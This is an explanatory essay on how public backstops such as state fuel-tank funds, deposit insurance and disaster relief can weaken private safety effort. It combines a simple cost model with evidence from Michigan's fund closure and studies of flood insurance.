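# How public backstops can reduce a private party's own safety effort

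## What public backstops are and which duties they can weaken

A public backstop is insurance, a guarantee, a rescue, testing or research that the public pays for and that a private party can count on. In Michigan in the early 1990s, for example, if a petrol station's underground tank leaked, a state fund paid for the clean-up and for the damage to the neighbours. Federal law still made station owners responsible for their tanks. They had to report a leak within a day, bring the tanks up to technical standards by set dates, and show that they could pay for a clean-up. Owners paid such funds a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank per year, whether the tank was new and double-walled or old and made of bare steel.

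Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compare that flat fee with the prices of one private insurer, which in 2004 charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for the oldest single-walled ones. Replacing an old tank lowers the annual premium under private insurance but not the state fund fee, so owners in a state fund have little reason to do more than the federal minimum. When Michigan closed its fund and sent owners to private insurers, leaks became less common there relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. Khuong (2025), in *FY24 State Fund Reviews*, reports that American state funds have paid out about $10.98 billion in total.

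The fund left owners with their own safety duties, meaning the precautions that law, contract or self-interest assigns to a party itself, even if others also help. Owners were still responsible for leak detection, corrosion protection and repairs. But the fund changed how much they gained by carrying out these duties and, to some extent, whether anyone enforced them. On paper, an owner had to comply with the technical standards to draw on a fund. William Foskett, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Yin and colleagues that states with the power to limit cover for non-compliance did not necessarily use it. Owners and legislators had come to think of the money as an entitlement, and withholding it would have left the leaked fuel in the ground.

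### Four kinds of backstop

| Kind | Examples | Own safety duties it can weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | A state fund that pays to clean up fuel leaks | Replacing old tanks, looking for leaks |
| Guarantee or expected rescue | Deposit insurance, pension guarantees, a bailout that everybody expects | Lending carefully, holding reserves against losses |
| Testing by a public body | State inspectors who check tanks, a government laboratory that tests AI models | The party's own testing |
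| Publicly funded research | A public programme to develop better leak detectors or safer AI systems | The party's own safety research |

Deposit insurance is in the second row despite its name because it works as a guarantee of the bank's debts, paying depositors when the bank cannot. When a rescue is only expected, the government has promised nothing, so it has no contract in which to set conditions. A state fund can attach conditions to its cover, whether or not it enforces them.

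Insurance and guarantees pay out after something has gone wrong. Testing and research do part of the safety work beforehand and may provide no compensation after an accident. One government can do both for the same firm. Michigan, for example, insured its tank owners and also inspected between 30 and 40 percent of tank facilities a year.

### Three ways a backstop can weaken a duty

The most familiar way a public backstop can weaken a party's safety effort is by reducing the party's share of the loss. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, give the standard reasoning. Without insurance, a person who might have a fire or a car accident bears the cost of both precautions and accidents, and weighs one against the other. With insurance, the person still pays for all of the precautions but gets only part of the benefit, because the insurer also saves money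 when an accident is avoided. So the person takes too little care. Taking less care, or more risk, because someone else bears part of the loss is called moral hazard.

Insurance reduces care only when the contract is incomplete. If an insurer could specify and enforce every precaution, full cover would not make anyone less careful. But a car policy cannot specify how attentive the driver must be, and a tank fund that lists technical standards without enforcing them has nearly the same problem.

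A backstop can also cause outsiders to stop watching a firm. Creditors, customers and private insurers who stand to lose if a firm is careless will check on it, charge it more or stop dealing with it. Economists call this pressure market discipline. A depositor whose savings are safe whatever happens has no reason to read the bank's accounts, so the depositor takes less care because someone else bears the loss. The bank's shareholders may stand to lose as much as before if the bank fails, but the bank can now borrow cheaply however it behaves. Similarly, commercial insurers reward tank owners for hiring particular firms to detect leaks and maintain the equipment, and that pressure disappears where a state fund has pushed those insurers out.

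Private effort can also fall because public effort already does part of the same job, which is called substitution or crowding out. This can happen without any insurance. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a bad leak costs the owner $100,000, none of it reimbursed, and that one tank in ten will leak badly in a given year unless someone catches the corrosion first. A private test costs $1,000 a year and catches half of these cases, so it saves the owner an expected $5,000 and is well worth buying. If the state then sends free inspectors who catch nine cases in ten, the chance of a bad leak drops to 1 percent. A private test would catch half of the remaining cases and save an expected $500 a year. That is less than the test costs, so the owner cancels it.

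Dropping the private test isn't moral hazard, because the owner still bears the whole loss. It isn't obviously bad either, since the chance of a bad leak falls from 5 percent with the test alone to 1 percent with the inspectors alone. But if the owner has misjudged the inspectors and they catch only three cases in ten, the chance is 7 percent, and the tank is less safe than before the state began inspecting.

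Parra and Winter define moral hazard more narrowly than most people do, as something that arises between parties to a contract. A factory that pollutes a river imposes a cost on the city downstream, but they don't count this as moral hazard because the two have no contract. They admit that the distinction is tenuous, since every such cost would qualify if law and custom were treated as one big social contract. Taken literally, their definition would also exclude a bank that expects a rescue nobody has promised. A definition that requires only that someone else bear part of the loss would include the expected rescue while still excluding substitution.

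These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A deductible addresses moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the covered party. A risk-based premium, a charge for cover that falls when the party takes more care, in effect does the same. Neither helps with the cancelled test, because its owner already bore the whole loss. Restoring market discipline mostly means leaving some outsider with enough at stake to keep watching.

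Public effort can also increase private effort. If inspectors tell an owner which of five tanks is corroding, the owner can direct repair money to that tank and prevent more leaks per dollar, and so may well spend more on repairs than before. Public effort of this kind complements private effort, an effect economists call crowding in.

### Where the term comes from

*On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the term "moral hazard" to fire insurers, and the earliest use it identifies is in an American underwriting guide first published in 1862. Insurers of that period used the term for bad character as well as temptation. In its 1867 guide, Aetna told agents to consider the moral hazard before anything else, and to check whether the applicant was quarrelsome, had been threatened, was short of money or had been trying to sell the business. Aetna also warned that nobody should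 ever be able to make money from a loss. Insurers charged a higher premium for a wooden building in a brick town, but refused to cover an applicant of doubtful character at any price.

Kenneth Arrow brought the term into economics in 1963, in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*. He wrote that insurance would ideally cover only events outside the insured person's control. But he noted that carelessness affects the chance of a fire, and that the cost of an illness depends on which doctor the patient chooses and how freely that doctor prescribes. Arrow treated this only as a practical limit on insurance. He thought the case for insurance of all sorts was "overwhelming", and wanted the government to provide it wherever a market had failed to emerge.

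Mark Pauly replied in a 1968 comment, *The economics of moral hazard*. He pointed out that a patient with full cover demands care as though it were free but pays for everybody's extra care through the premium, and so may sensibly prefer not to buy full cover. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a brief retrospective on the exchange, quotes his remark that using more care when insured is a matter "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". It also quotes Arrow's reply, in which he accepted that complete insurance is no longer optimal once the insurance itself changes demand.

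According to Grignon, Hurley and colleagues in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Arrow and Pauly disagreed about whether the market had failed because they judged it against different standards. Arrow thought it had failed because it didn't provide full cover, which people would buy at a fair price if anyone could offer it. Pauly compared the market with the best cover available given how people actually behave, and concluded that it was giving customers what they wanted.

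Grignon and colleagues also note that the whole argument was about ex post moral hazard, which is how much people spend once they are ill. Own safety duties mostly concern ex ante moral hazard, which is how much care people take beforehand, and the two effects may differ in strength. Baker's review suggests that insurance changes what people do to recover from a loss more than what they do to prevent one. This seems plausible, since health insurance sends people to the doctor more often but probably leads few of them to fall ill on purpose. A large effect of insurance on medical bills is therefore weak evidence that a backstop will make anyone less careful.

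Economists came to use "insurance" for almost any arrangement in which one party carries another's risk. According to Baker's survey of the literature, by the 1990s writers were finding moral hazard in bank regulation, pension guarantees, bankruptcy and welfare payments. Work published in the 1970s had already raised much the same concern about banks as about tank funds, that the government charges everyone it protects a price that ignores how risky they are. In disaster relief, the term "charity hazard" describes the habit of buying too little insurance or taking too few precautions because relief will probably come.

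### When less private effort is no loss

Baker disputes the popular inference that, because protecting people from the consequences of bad behaviour encourages it, less protection is always better. The inference rests on a model in which money fully makes up for the loss, the insured person controls whether the loss happens, and insurers do nothing to counteract the incentive they create. None of these assumptions holds for a worker who might lose a hand in a machine that the employer chose. They hold better for a station owner deciding when to replace a tank, though the state funds did not pay for new equipment or for business lost during a clean-up, so the owner still had some reason to be careful.

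Even where a backstop does reduce effort, the party may have been doing too much before. A station owner might spend $3,000 a year on a precaution that prevents $2,000 a year of expected harm, because a single $100,000 bill would close the station. A fund that spreads such bills over thousands of stations removes the reason for that extra spending. If the owner then drops the precaution, society is $1,000 a year better off.

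Public work may also be cheaper. One laboratory can test a new leak detector on behalf of every station in the country, so there is little reason for each station to run the test itself.

A backstop may also prevent a harm larger than the carelessness it causes. Deposit insurance exists largely to stop bank runs. The tank funds do something similar on a smaller scale. An unrepaired leak keeps growing and can reach a town's drinking water, so prompt funding is itself a safety measure. Foskett defended his colleagues' leniency on this ground, saying they cared more about getting sites cleaned up than about punishing owners who had broken the rules.

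Theory partly supports this caution. Arnott and Stiglitz (1990), in *The Welfare Economics of Moral Hazard*, observe that weaker incentives to avoid accidents do not by themselves show that a market is inefficient. Showing inefficiency requires identifying an intervention that would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. They argue that such an intervention generally exists where there is moral hazard, assuming that government intervention costs nothing, which is a large assumption. Grubel (1971), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Moral Hazard*, concludes that moral hazard does not necessarily defeat the case for public schemes.

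Anyone judging a backstop has to ask whether private effort fell, whether total safety fell once the public's own effort is counted, and what alternative the backstop is being compared with.

The verdict on the state tank funds depends on the alternative they are compared with, which is the question people most often skip. A flat-fee fund looks poor next to private insurance with risk-based premiums, which Michigan's owners could buy by 1995. But when the states set up their funds in the late 1980s, private cover was scarce and expensive, and the realistic alternative for many stations was no cover. Cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than a small station will ever earn. Its owner is then judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm the station may cause, and is not deterred by the harm beyond what they can pay. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance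 Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, find that small firms do escape fines for leaks through bankruptcy, which weakens their incentive to prevent leaks. Compared with no cover, a fund may reduce care very little, because owners had little reason to be careful without it, and it does get leaked fuel cleaned up. A state can also keep its fund and change the terms. EPA (2024) suggests that some states may wish to offer owners incentives to upgrade or remove ageing tanks before they fail.

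## How cover for losses changes spending on safety

Suppose a firm runs a plant that might have a serious accident in any given year. Spending more on safety makes the accident less likely, and the firm has to decide how much to spend. Let x be its safety spending for the year, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, L the loss if the accident happens, and s the share of the loss that the public covers. The firm pays for all of its safety spending but only for the remaining share, 1 − s, of any loss. Its expected cost for the year is

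x + (1 − s) · p(x) · L

and it chooses the x that makes this sum smallest. Without public cover (s = 0), this is the basic model in Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. The sum is the same whether the government has promised to pay the share s or the firm merely expects it to, as in charity hazard.

### What the last dollar of safety saves

The firm keeps adding to its safety spending as long as another dollar saves it more than a dollar. It stops where

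1 = (1 − s) · [−p′(x)] · L

Here p′(x) is the change in the chance of an accident per extra dollar spent on safety. It is negative because spending lowers the chance, so the minus sign makes the saving positive. The left side is the last dollar spent, and the right side is the part of the resulting saving that goes to the firm. Society bears the whole loss, so the best level of spending for society meets the same condition with s = 0. A larger s makes the right side smaller at every level of spending, so the firm spends less on safety.

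Take an invented plant where an accident would cost $200m. With no safety spending the chance of an accident is 10 percent a year, and it falls as spending rises according to p(x) = 0.10·e^(−x/5), with x in millions of dollars. Each extra $5m therefore cuts the remaining chance by about 63 percent. Multiplying the slope by the loss gives 4·e^(−x/5), so the first dollar of safety spending saves about $4 in expected losses and later dollars save less. Setting (1 − s)·4·e^(−x/5) equal to 1 gives

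x = 5 · ln[4(1 − s)]

or zero where this would be negative.

| Share the public covers | Safety spending | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total social cost | Paid by the firm | Paid by the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.93m | 2.5% | $5.00m | $11.93m | $11.93m | 0 |
| 25% | $5.49m | 3.3% | $6.67m | $12.16m | $10.49m | $1.67m |
| 50% | $3.47m | 5% | $10.00m | $13.47m | $8.47m | $5.00m |
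| 75% | 0 | 10% | $20.00m | $20.00m | $5.00m | $15.00m |

Total social cost, which is safety spending plus the expected loss, rises slowly at first as public cover increases, because the firm first cuts the spending that was barely worthwhile. Covering a quarter of the loss adds only $0.23m a year. Covering three quarters adds about $8m, because by then the firm has also dropped its most useful precautions. The taxpayers' bill also grows faster than the share of the loss they cover. With three-quarters cover, they pay $15m a year, compared with $3.75m if the firm had kept spending $6.93m on safety.

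Safety spending can reach zero well before the public covers all losses. At 75 percent cover, the first dollar of care still saves $4, but only $1 of that goes to the firm, so the firm gains nothing by spending it. Whether spending reaches zero early depends on the shape of p(x). Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, assumes that the first bit of care is extremely effective, so a firm with anything at stake always takes some care. Care also need not decline smoothly. Arnott and Stiglitz (1988), in *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard*, show that effort can jump as the terms of a policy change, and need not even move in one direction, although the underlying functions are well behaved. A simpler source of jumps is a precaution that can't be bought in part. If a $6m containment system saves $12m in expected losses, a firm buys it at 49 percent cover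 but not at 51 percent.

### Flat and risk-based premiums

So far the firm has received its cover free. Suppose it now has to pay a flat fee, as petrol station owners did for their tanks. The fee is the same whether the firm spends nothing on safety or $10m, so it doesn't change how much the firm saves by spending another dollar on safety, and its safety spending stays the same. This is true even if the fee pays for the whole scheme. If the fund charges $15m a year for 75 percent cover, the fund breaks even and the firm bears the full social cost of $20m, but the firm still spends nothing on safety.

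A flat fee does affect whether the firm builds the plant at all. With free 75 percent cover, the plant costs its owner $5m a year in expected losses, so an owner who expects to earn $6m from it will build it, even though it costs society $20m. A $15m fee would deter that owner. Shavell separates the decision to engage in a risky activity from the decision about how much care to take, and a flat fee can correct the first without affecting the second. Flat fees are common in large public schemes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that the American programmes for terrorism losses and nuclear accidents both charge essentially flat rates.

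A risk-based premium works differently. Let the premium equal the payout that the insurer should expect given the firm's actual care, which is s·p(x)·L. The firm's cost is then

x + (1 − s) · p(x) · L + s · p(x) · L = x + p(x) · L

The share s no longer appears, so the firm spends $6.93m on safety however much cover it has. With 75 percent cover, its premium would be $15m if it spent nothing on safety and $3.75m if it spent the $6.93m.

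Real insurers see only some of what a firm does. Shavell's example is an electric utility with a nuclear plant. An insurer can easily check whether the utility has installed a safety device, but will find it hard to judge how well the utility trains its operators. Still, a premium that only partly reflects the firm's care helps a great deal. Suppose the premium reflects only half of care's effect on the expected payout. The firm with 75 percent cover then spends $4.58m on safety, the chance of an accident is 4 percent, and the total social cost is $12.58m. This removes more than nine tenths of the waste that remains under a flat fee.

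### When the insurer cannot see the care

An insurer that cannot observe x at all has to set its price by the care it expects. In the example, a private insurer selling 50 percent cover can work out that the firm will spend $3.47m on safety, so it charges $5m. The firm's total cost is $13.47m, against $11.93m without insurance, because the premium already reflects its reduced care. Full cover would cost the firm even more, since it would take no care and the premium would be $20m.

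This gives buyers of private insurance a reason to limit their cover. A firm that cared only about its average costs would buy no cover on these terms. One that disliked risk would buy some, and might invite the insurer's engineers in to get a better price. According to Parra and Winter, when the insurer can't observe care, a customer who dislikes risk always does best with partial cover. If taxpayers meet the cost of a public backstop, they pay the extra $1.5m or so, and the firm has no reason to ask for less cover.

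One remedy is a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the covered party pays. If the loss is always $200m, a $100m deductible is equivalent to 50 percent cover and produces the same $3.47m of safety spending. The deductible therefore raises safety spending only by reducing cover. Restoring spending to $6.93m would require a $200m deductible, which would leave no cover.

Monitoring can work better. Suppose a public insurer offers 75 percent cover on condition that the firm spends $6.93m on safety, and refuses to pay if it finds after an accident that the firm spent less. A firm that complies has an expected cost of $8.18m. A firm that cheats saves money only if the chance of being found out is below about 30 percent. So the checks don't have to be very good, as long as the insurer does refuse to pay when it finds cheating. An unenforced condition, like those of some state tank funds,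 has the same effect on the firm as free cover.

Insurers can also encourage care by raising a customer's premium after an accident. Parra and Winter find that in a competitive market this works only if accidents reveal something about the customer's underlying risk. If everyone already knows that risk, a rival insurer has no reason to charge more because of last year's accident, so the customer can switch to avoid the increase. A public fund without competitors could impose a surcharge anyway. But for rare disasters the surcharge may come too late to have much effect. In the example, a firm that takes no care still has a better than even chance of going six years without an accident.

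### Firms that cannot pay

The calculations up to this point assume that the firm can pay its share of a $200m loss. Many firms can't. If a firm's assets are worth y, the most it can lose is y, so with no public cover it minimises

x + p(x) · min(y, L)

A firm worth $50m can lose at most $50m in a $200m accident, so it behaves as if the public were covering the other three quarters of the loss. This gives it less reason to spend on safety, even though nobody has promised to cover its losses. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. He shows that firms with very few assets take no care, and that above that level care rises with assets.

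Now let the public pay whatever part of the loss exceeds $50m.

| Firm's assets | Safety spending without public cover | Safety spending when the public pays losses above $50m |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | 0 | 0 |
| $100m | $3.47m | 0 |
| $200m or more | $6.93m | 0 |

The same backstop removes all of the rich firm's safety spending but none of the poor firm's, because a backstop weakens only incentives that existed before it. Covering the poor firm clearly benefits the people who would be harmed, because they would now collect the other $150m on top of the firm's $50m, and an accident is no more likely than before.

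The figure of zero safety spending is slightly too low for the poor firm. In the 1986 model, care takes effort rather than money, so the firm keeps all its assets to pay damages with. If the firm instead pays for care in cash, as most firms do, each dollar it spends on safety is a dollar it can no longer lose in a judgment, which makes care a little cheaper. On that assumption, the $50m firm spends about $0.4m. Shavell notes in the 2005 paper that this effect could in theory even lead a poor firm to take too much care, but that it matters less when accidents are less likely.

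Cover can increase care for a firm like this. If the $50m firm must insure the full $200m with a private insurer that observes its precautions, the premium reflects the insurer's exposure to the whole $200m. The firm's cost becomes x + p(x)·L, and it spends $6.93m on safety instead of nothing. In a smaller example from Shavell, a person with assets of $100,000 gains only $100 by lowering the risk of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of cover at a price that reflects care, the same improvement saves $500 in premiums.

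The firm won't buy such a policy voluntarily, because without insurance it expects to lose only $5m a year (a 10 percent chance of losing $50m). With the policy, it would pay $11.93m in premiums and safety spending, mostly to protect other people from losses it would never have paid for. This is the case for making insurance compulsory. Yin and colleagues add that a mandate is easier for a regulator to enforce than a list of precautions, because the regulator only has to confirm that each firm has a policy.

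Compulsory insurance can reduce spending on safety when the insurer can't observe how much care the insured party takes. Shavell describes a utility worth $200m that must buy a $1bn policy for its nuclear plant. Once insured, it may decide against more frequent inspections or better training if neither would change its premium. Without the requirement, it might have bought little or no insurance and paid for both measures to reduce the risk of losing its own $200m.

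The liability rule also matters. The model so far has used strict liability, under which the firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than a required level of care. Shavell shows that a negligence rule keeps poorer firms careful. If courts in the example require $6.93m of safety spending and judge it accurately, any firm with more than about $74m will comply, whereas under strict liability a firm needs $200m before it spends that much. By the same arithmetic, a rich firm under a negligence rule keeps spending $6.93m until the public covers about 63 percent of its liability, then spends much less. If courts often misjudge how careful a firm has been, the threshold is less sharp.

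### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

In the example, safety spending makes an accident less likely but no less costly. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) calls this "self-protection", and calls spending that reduces the size of a loss "self-insurance". A burglar alarm is self-protection, while fire sprinklers are self-insurance because they limit a fire's damage but don't prevent it from starting. Precautions against earthquakes can only be self-insurance, and driving slowly is both.

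The best form of cost-sharing depends on whether care changes the chance of an accident or the size of the loss. Parra and Winter report that where care changes only the chance, the best contract is a deductible with full cover above it. The insured party can't influence how bad the accident will be, so there is nothing to gain by making it pay more for a worse one. Where care changes only the size of the loss, a deductible works poorly. A firm with a $50m deductible gains nothing from sprinklers that would reduce a $200m fire to $120m, because it pays $50m either way. The firm should instead bear part of the large losses, and the insurer can safely cover the small ones in full.

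If the premium falls when the insured person takes more care, insurance can push the two kinds of spending in opposite directions. Suppose a person has $100,000 and a 30 percent chance of losing $90,000. A precaution that costs $4,000 lowers the chance to 25 percent, which saves $4,500 on average. Someone uninsured might sensibly refuse it, because if the loss happens anyway, they are left with $6,000 instead of $10,000, and they may fear that outcome more than they value the average saving. A person whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth would refuse. Full insurance at a fair price removes the bad outcome, and the $4,000 precaution then lowers the premium by $4,500. The person therefore buys the precaution, so insurance has increased self-protection.

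Fear of ruin increases spending on self-insurance, which means measures that reduce the size of a loss. Such a measure helps when the person is poorest, so an uninsured person will pay more for it than it saves on average, but once insured will pay only what it saves. This drop in spending does not by itself make anybody worse off.

A backstop with a flat fee or no fee would not increase self-protection in this way, since the increase in the example comes entirely from the $4,500 cut in the premium.

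### Reputation, short horizons and misjudged risks

An accident can cost a firm more than the damages. Suppose the plant's owner would also lose $50m because customers would leave, and no fund would replace that money. With 75 percent public cover, the firm has $100m at stake and spends $3.47m on safety, whereas the basic model predicted it would spend nothing. Trout's review of the literature suggests that the threat of losing customers has the strongest effect when the victims are the firm's customers and can tell how safe its products are. The effect is weaker when an accident harms strangers, such as people living near a refinery.

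A firm that fails also loses its future profits, which writers on banking call its charter value. This gives a firm with few assets more reason to spend on safety. A firm with assets of $50m and future profits worth $100m has $150m to lose, and without public cover it spends $5.49m on safety. If the public pays the excess losses and keeps the firm in business, the future profits are no longer at risk and its safety spending falls to zero. A rescue can therefore reduce safety spending by more than the firm's balance sheet suggests. But the wish to survive can also lead a firm to spend less on safety. Trout discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm in more danger from poor profits than from lawsuits cuts safety to save cash, and takes even less care than its limited assets would predict.

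The people who decide on safety spending may have left by the time an accident happens. A manager who stops all safety spending at the example plant and leaves after four years has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no accident. A risk-based premium has an advantage over liability alone here, because the firm pays for neglect in the same year. Trout concedes that insurers have a similar problem, since underwriters may be rewarded for selling policies now and leave the claims to their successors.

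Finally, firms may misjudge the risk. People often treat a very small chance of disaster as though it were zero, and Trout cites research that finds the same habit among managers, though older firms in industries that have had disasters handle such risks better. In the example, a firm that believed the initial chance of an accident was 2.5 percent, when it was 10 percent, would spend nothing on safety even if it had to bear the whole loss, so a public backstop could not make it any less careful. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that insurers are better than most firms at estimating rare losses. An insurer that knew the true figure and priced full cover accordingly could get this firm to spend $6.93m on safety. But the firm would have to be made to buy the policy, since the policy and precautions together would cost $11.93m a year and it thinks its expected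 loss is only $5m.

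## Evidence from public insurance and disaster relief

If the model is right, an owner who pays a flat fee for cover should take less care than one whose premium depends on risk. Michigan came close to testing this when it closed its tank fund. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1m of cover per leak, whether from a state fund or a private insurer, so Michigan's owners had similar cover before and after the closure. The closure mainly changed how they paid for it, from a flat fee to a premium based on risk.

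### Fuel tanks in three states

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. Tank owners' fees covered only a small part of the expected clean-up costs, and drivers paid most of the rest through a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the funds in Michigan and Illinois insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund open. Michigan's fund needed another $234m, but the public opposed a higher tax, and in 1994 the legislature voted to close the fund to new claims. From July 1995, tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

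Yin and colleagues compare leaks in Michigan with leaks in the two states that kept their funds. Their records cover about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003, including those at sites that closed during that period. Owners had no real choice between the two kinds of cover, because the funds were so heavily subsidised that practically everyone used one where it existed. The comparison therefore avoids a common problem in insurance studies, which is that careless people may be the most eager to buy a policy.

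| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (closed its fund) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal deadlines in 1993 and 1998 forced owners to upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's did. That gap is 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate, hence the study's finding that closing the fund cut leaks by more than 20 percent. Michigan had about 26,000 facilities, so the gap amounts to about 400 leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, the state avoided about $400m in costs. This figure excludes harm to people's health from contaminated water and doesn't subtract what owners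 spent on replacing tanks early.

Nobody kept systematic records of repairs and maintenance, so Yin and colleagues inferred what owners did from which tanks stayed in use. Owners in Michigan and Illinois closed facilities at almost the same rate, but the ones that closed in Michigan were leakier, which accounts for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois. The other half came from facilities that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. Owners of these Michigan facilities cut their number of tanks by 16 percent and had no more tanks over 20 years old than before. In Illinois, the number of tanks that old per facility rose by 31 percent.

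Under private insurance, a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them now instead of next year. Yin and colleagues estimate that making a $100,000 replacement a year earlier costs the owner about $2,700, so the premium savings are enough to justify replacing the tanks now.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Only one state changed its policy, so the estimate includes anything else that affected leaks in Michigan after 1995. The study's small margins of error account for mistakes in the records but not for these other influences. Michigan also began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 per 100 facilities instead of 2.56. By this measure, the closure prevented about 2,000 leaks, not 3,200, and saved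 about $245m.

Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners also reported fewer of their leaks once a report could raise their premiums by 10 to 20 percent. An owner who concealed a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, inspectors checked the ground whenever a tank was removed, and buyers normally tested the soil before buying a site. Owners who reported promptly also had the clean-up paid for.

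A rush of claims before the fund closed could also explain the drop in Michigan's leak rate. North Carolina's Department of Environmental Quality notes that state funds also helped owners clean up existing contamination from old tanks. Michigan owners who heard in 1994 that the money was about to stop therefore had a reason to look for old leaks and report them. That would raise the leak rate before the change and lower it afterwards, even if nobody became more careful. But the effect of a rush should fade, and Michigan's rate stayed below Illinois's in most years after 1995.

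The fall in leaks was probably real, although it may have been smaller than the headline figure. By 2007 nine more states had closed their funds to new claims, and Yin and colleagues suggest repeating the test there. That test would still compare two ways of charging for cover, so it could not show how careful owners would be without cover.

### Relief that a government cannot refuse

With disaster relief, the main worry is charity hazard. James Buchanan described the underlying problem in 1975 and called it the Samaritan's dilemma.

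Suppose a household has a 2 percent chance each year of a flood that would cost it $100,000. Insurance priced to match the expected loss would cost $2,000 a year. If the government gives uninsured flood victims $40,000, an uninsured household bears only $60,000 of the damage, for an expected loss of $1,200 a year. An insured household gets no relief because its insurer has already paid. It therefore pays for $100,000 of coverage but gains only $60,000 of extra protection, so many households will not buy insurance.

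A government can't credibly announce that it will never pay for flood damage. If households believed the announcement, most would insure and few would need help. But once a flood has happened, refusing relief can't make uninsured households insure against it and would only leave people in ruined houses, so the government pays. Households can foresee this, so the announcement has no effect. Even a well-informed and well-meaning government can fail in this way, because it has no way to commit itself in advance.

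Congress gave relief as early as 1803, when it suspended bond payments for merchants in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, after a fire, according to the Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma*. Presidents declared 191 disasters between 1961 and 1970, and 597 between 2001 and 2010. Politicians give relief partly out of compassion, but it can also win them votes, which gives them even less reason to refuse. *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2013) cites earlier research which found that the federal government spends more on relief in election years and in swing states.

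Households usually receive much less than the $40,000 in the example. The average federal grant to repair a home has been about $4,000, and the maximum in 2012 was $31,900. Most federal disaster money goes to state and local governments for debris removal and public buildings. If households know this, charity hazard should be fairly weak.

### Does federal aid reduce flood insurance?

Comparing places that receive more and less disaster aid can't show whether aid discourages people from buying insurance. Where more people have insurance, fewer need aid, so aid and insurance will move in opposite directions even if aid has no effect on what people buy. A bad flood pushes them in the same direction, because it brings aid and also frightens people into buying insurance.

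Kousky and colleagues used election politics to isolate the effect of disaster aid on flood insurance purchases. A county that matters in a close presidential race tends to get more relief after a given flood, but the race should not otherwise affect residents' demand for flood insurance. If purchases change after the extra aid, the aid is the likely cause. The method fails if elections affect purchases in some other way, for example if campaigning politicians also talk about flood risk.

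The 2013 version of the study covered Florida from 2000 to 2009. When the average grant in a postcode area rose by $1,000, average cover per policy fell by between $5,322 and $6,350. Average cover fell by nearly $18,700 in areas with the largest grants but rose by more than $20,500 in areas with the smallest. Kousky and colleagues suggest that people who received very little learned that relief would not fully compensate them.

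Using nationwide data from 2000 to 2011, Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018) found in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* that grants reduced the average flood insurance cover bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000. This reduction is larger than the average flood grant of $2,984, but it is only about 3 percent of average cover.

Federal grants didn't change how many households had flood insurance, probably because the law requires many aid recipients to buy a policy. The government sets this requirement before the next flood, while it is still willing to insist on it. Kousky and colleagues say they don't know how many people would drop their insurance without the requirement. They found no consistent effect from low-interest federal loans, which households must repay and so still bear most of the loss themselves.

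*Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* reports the opposite result for grants and other payouts. The year after a county received federal money, its number of flood policies rose by 5.2 percent and their total value by 4.6 percent. This need not contradict the other findings, since the floods that bring the money also remind people to insure, and recipients may have to buy a policy. Grants to local governments may also matter, since fewer households insure when their county receives more federal money for clean-up and rebuilding.

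Among homeowners in New York City's flood-prone areas, those who had received federal disaster aid in the past were 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to have flood insurance, after allowing for income and other differences. Wharton Risk Center's *Characteristics of Insurance Purchasers* (2017) also lists past aid among the signs that a household is less likely to insure. The New York gap does not necessarily mean a much larger charity hazard there, because the government gives this aid for uninsured losses. People who received it were therefore more likely to have been uninsured in the first place, and some may have stayed that way.

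All these figures measure how much insurance people buy, not whether they protect their homes. A study by Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt, described by the Cato Institute, comes closer to measuring precautions. They examined 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012, and found that countries that had received more foreign aid in the past had less incentive to take their own protective measures. The study concerns governments that expect rescue, rather than private parties.

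### Why insured households often take more care

In surveys, households with disaster insurance usually take at least as many precautions as those without it. *Moral hazard in natural disaster insurance markets* (2017) applied four statistical models to surveys from Germany and the United States and found no moral hazard.

Interviewers telephoned more than 1,000 homeowners in flood-prone parts of New York City about six months after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Homeowners with flood insurance were more likely to have built with water-resistant materials, fitted a water-resistant floor and raised their electrical equipment above flood level. The federal flood insurance programme gave no discount for any of these measures. If insurance simply reduced people's own safety effort, insured homeowners would be expected to have done less than uninsured ones.

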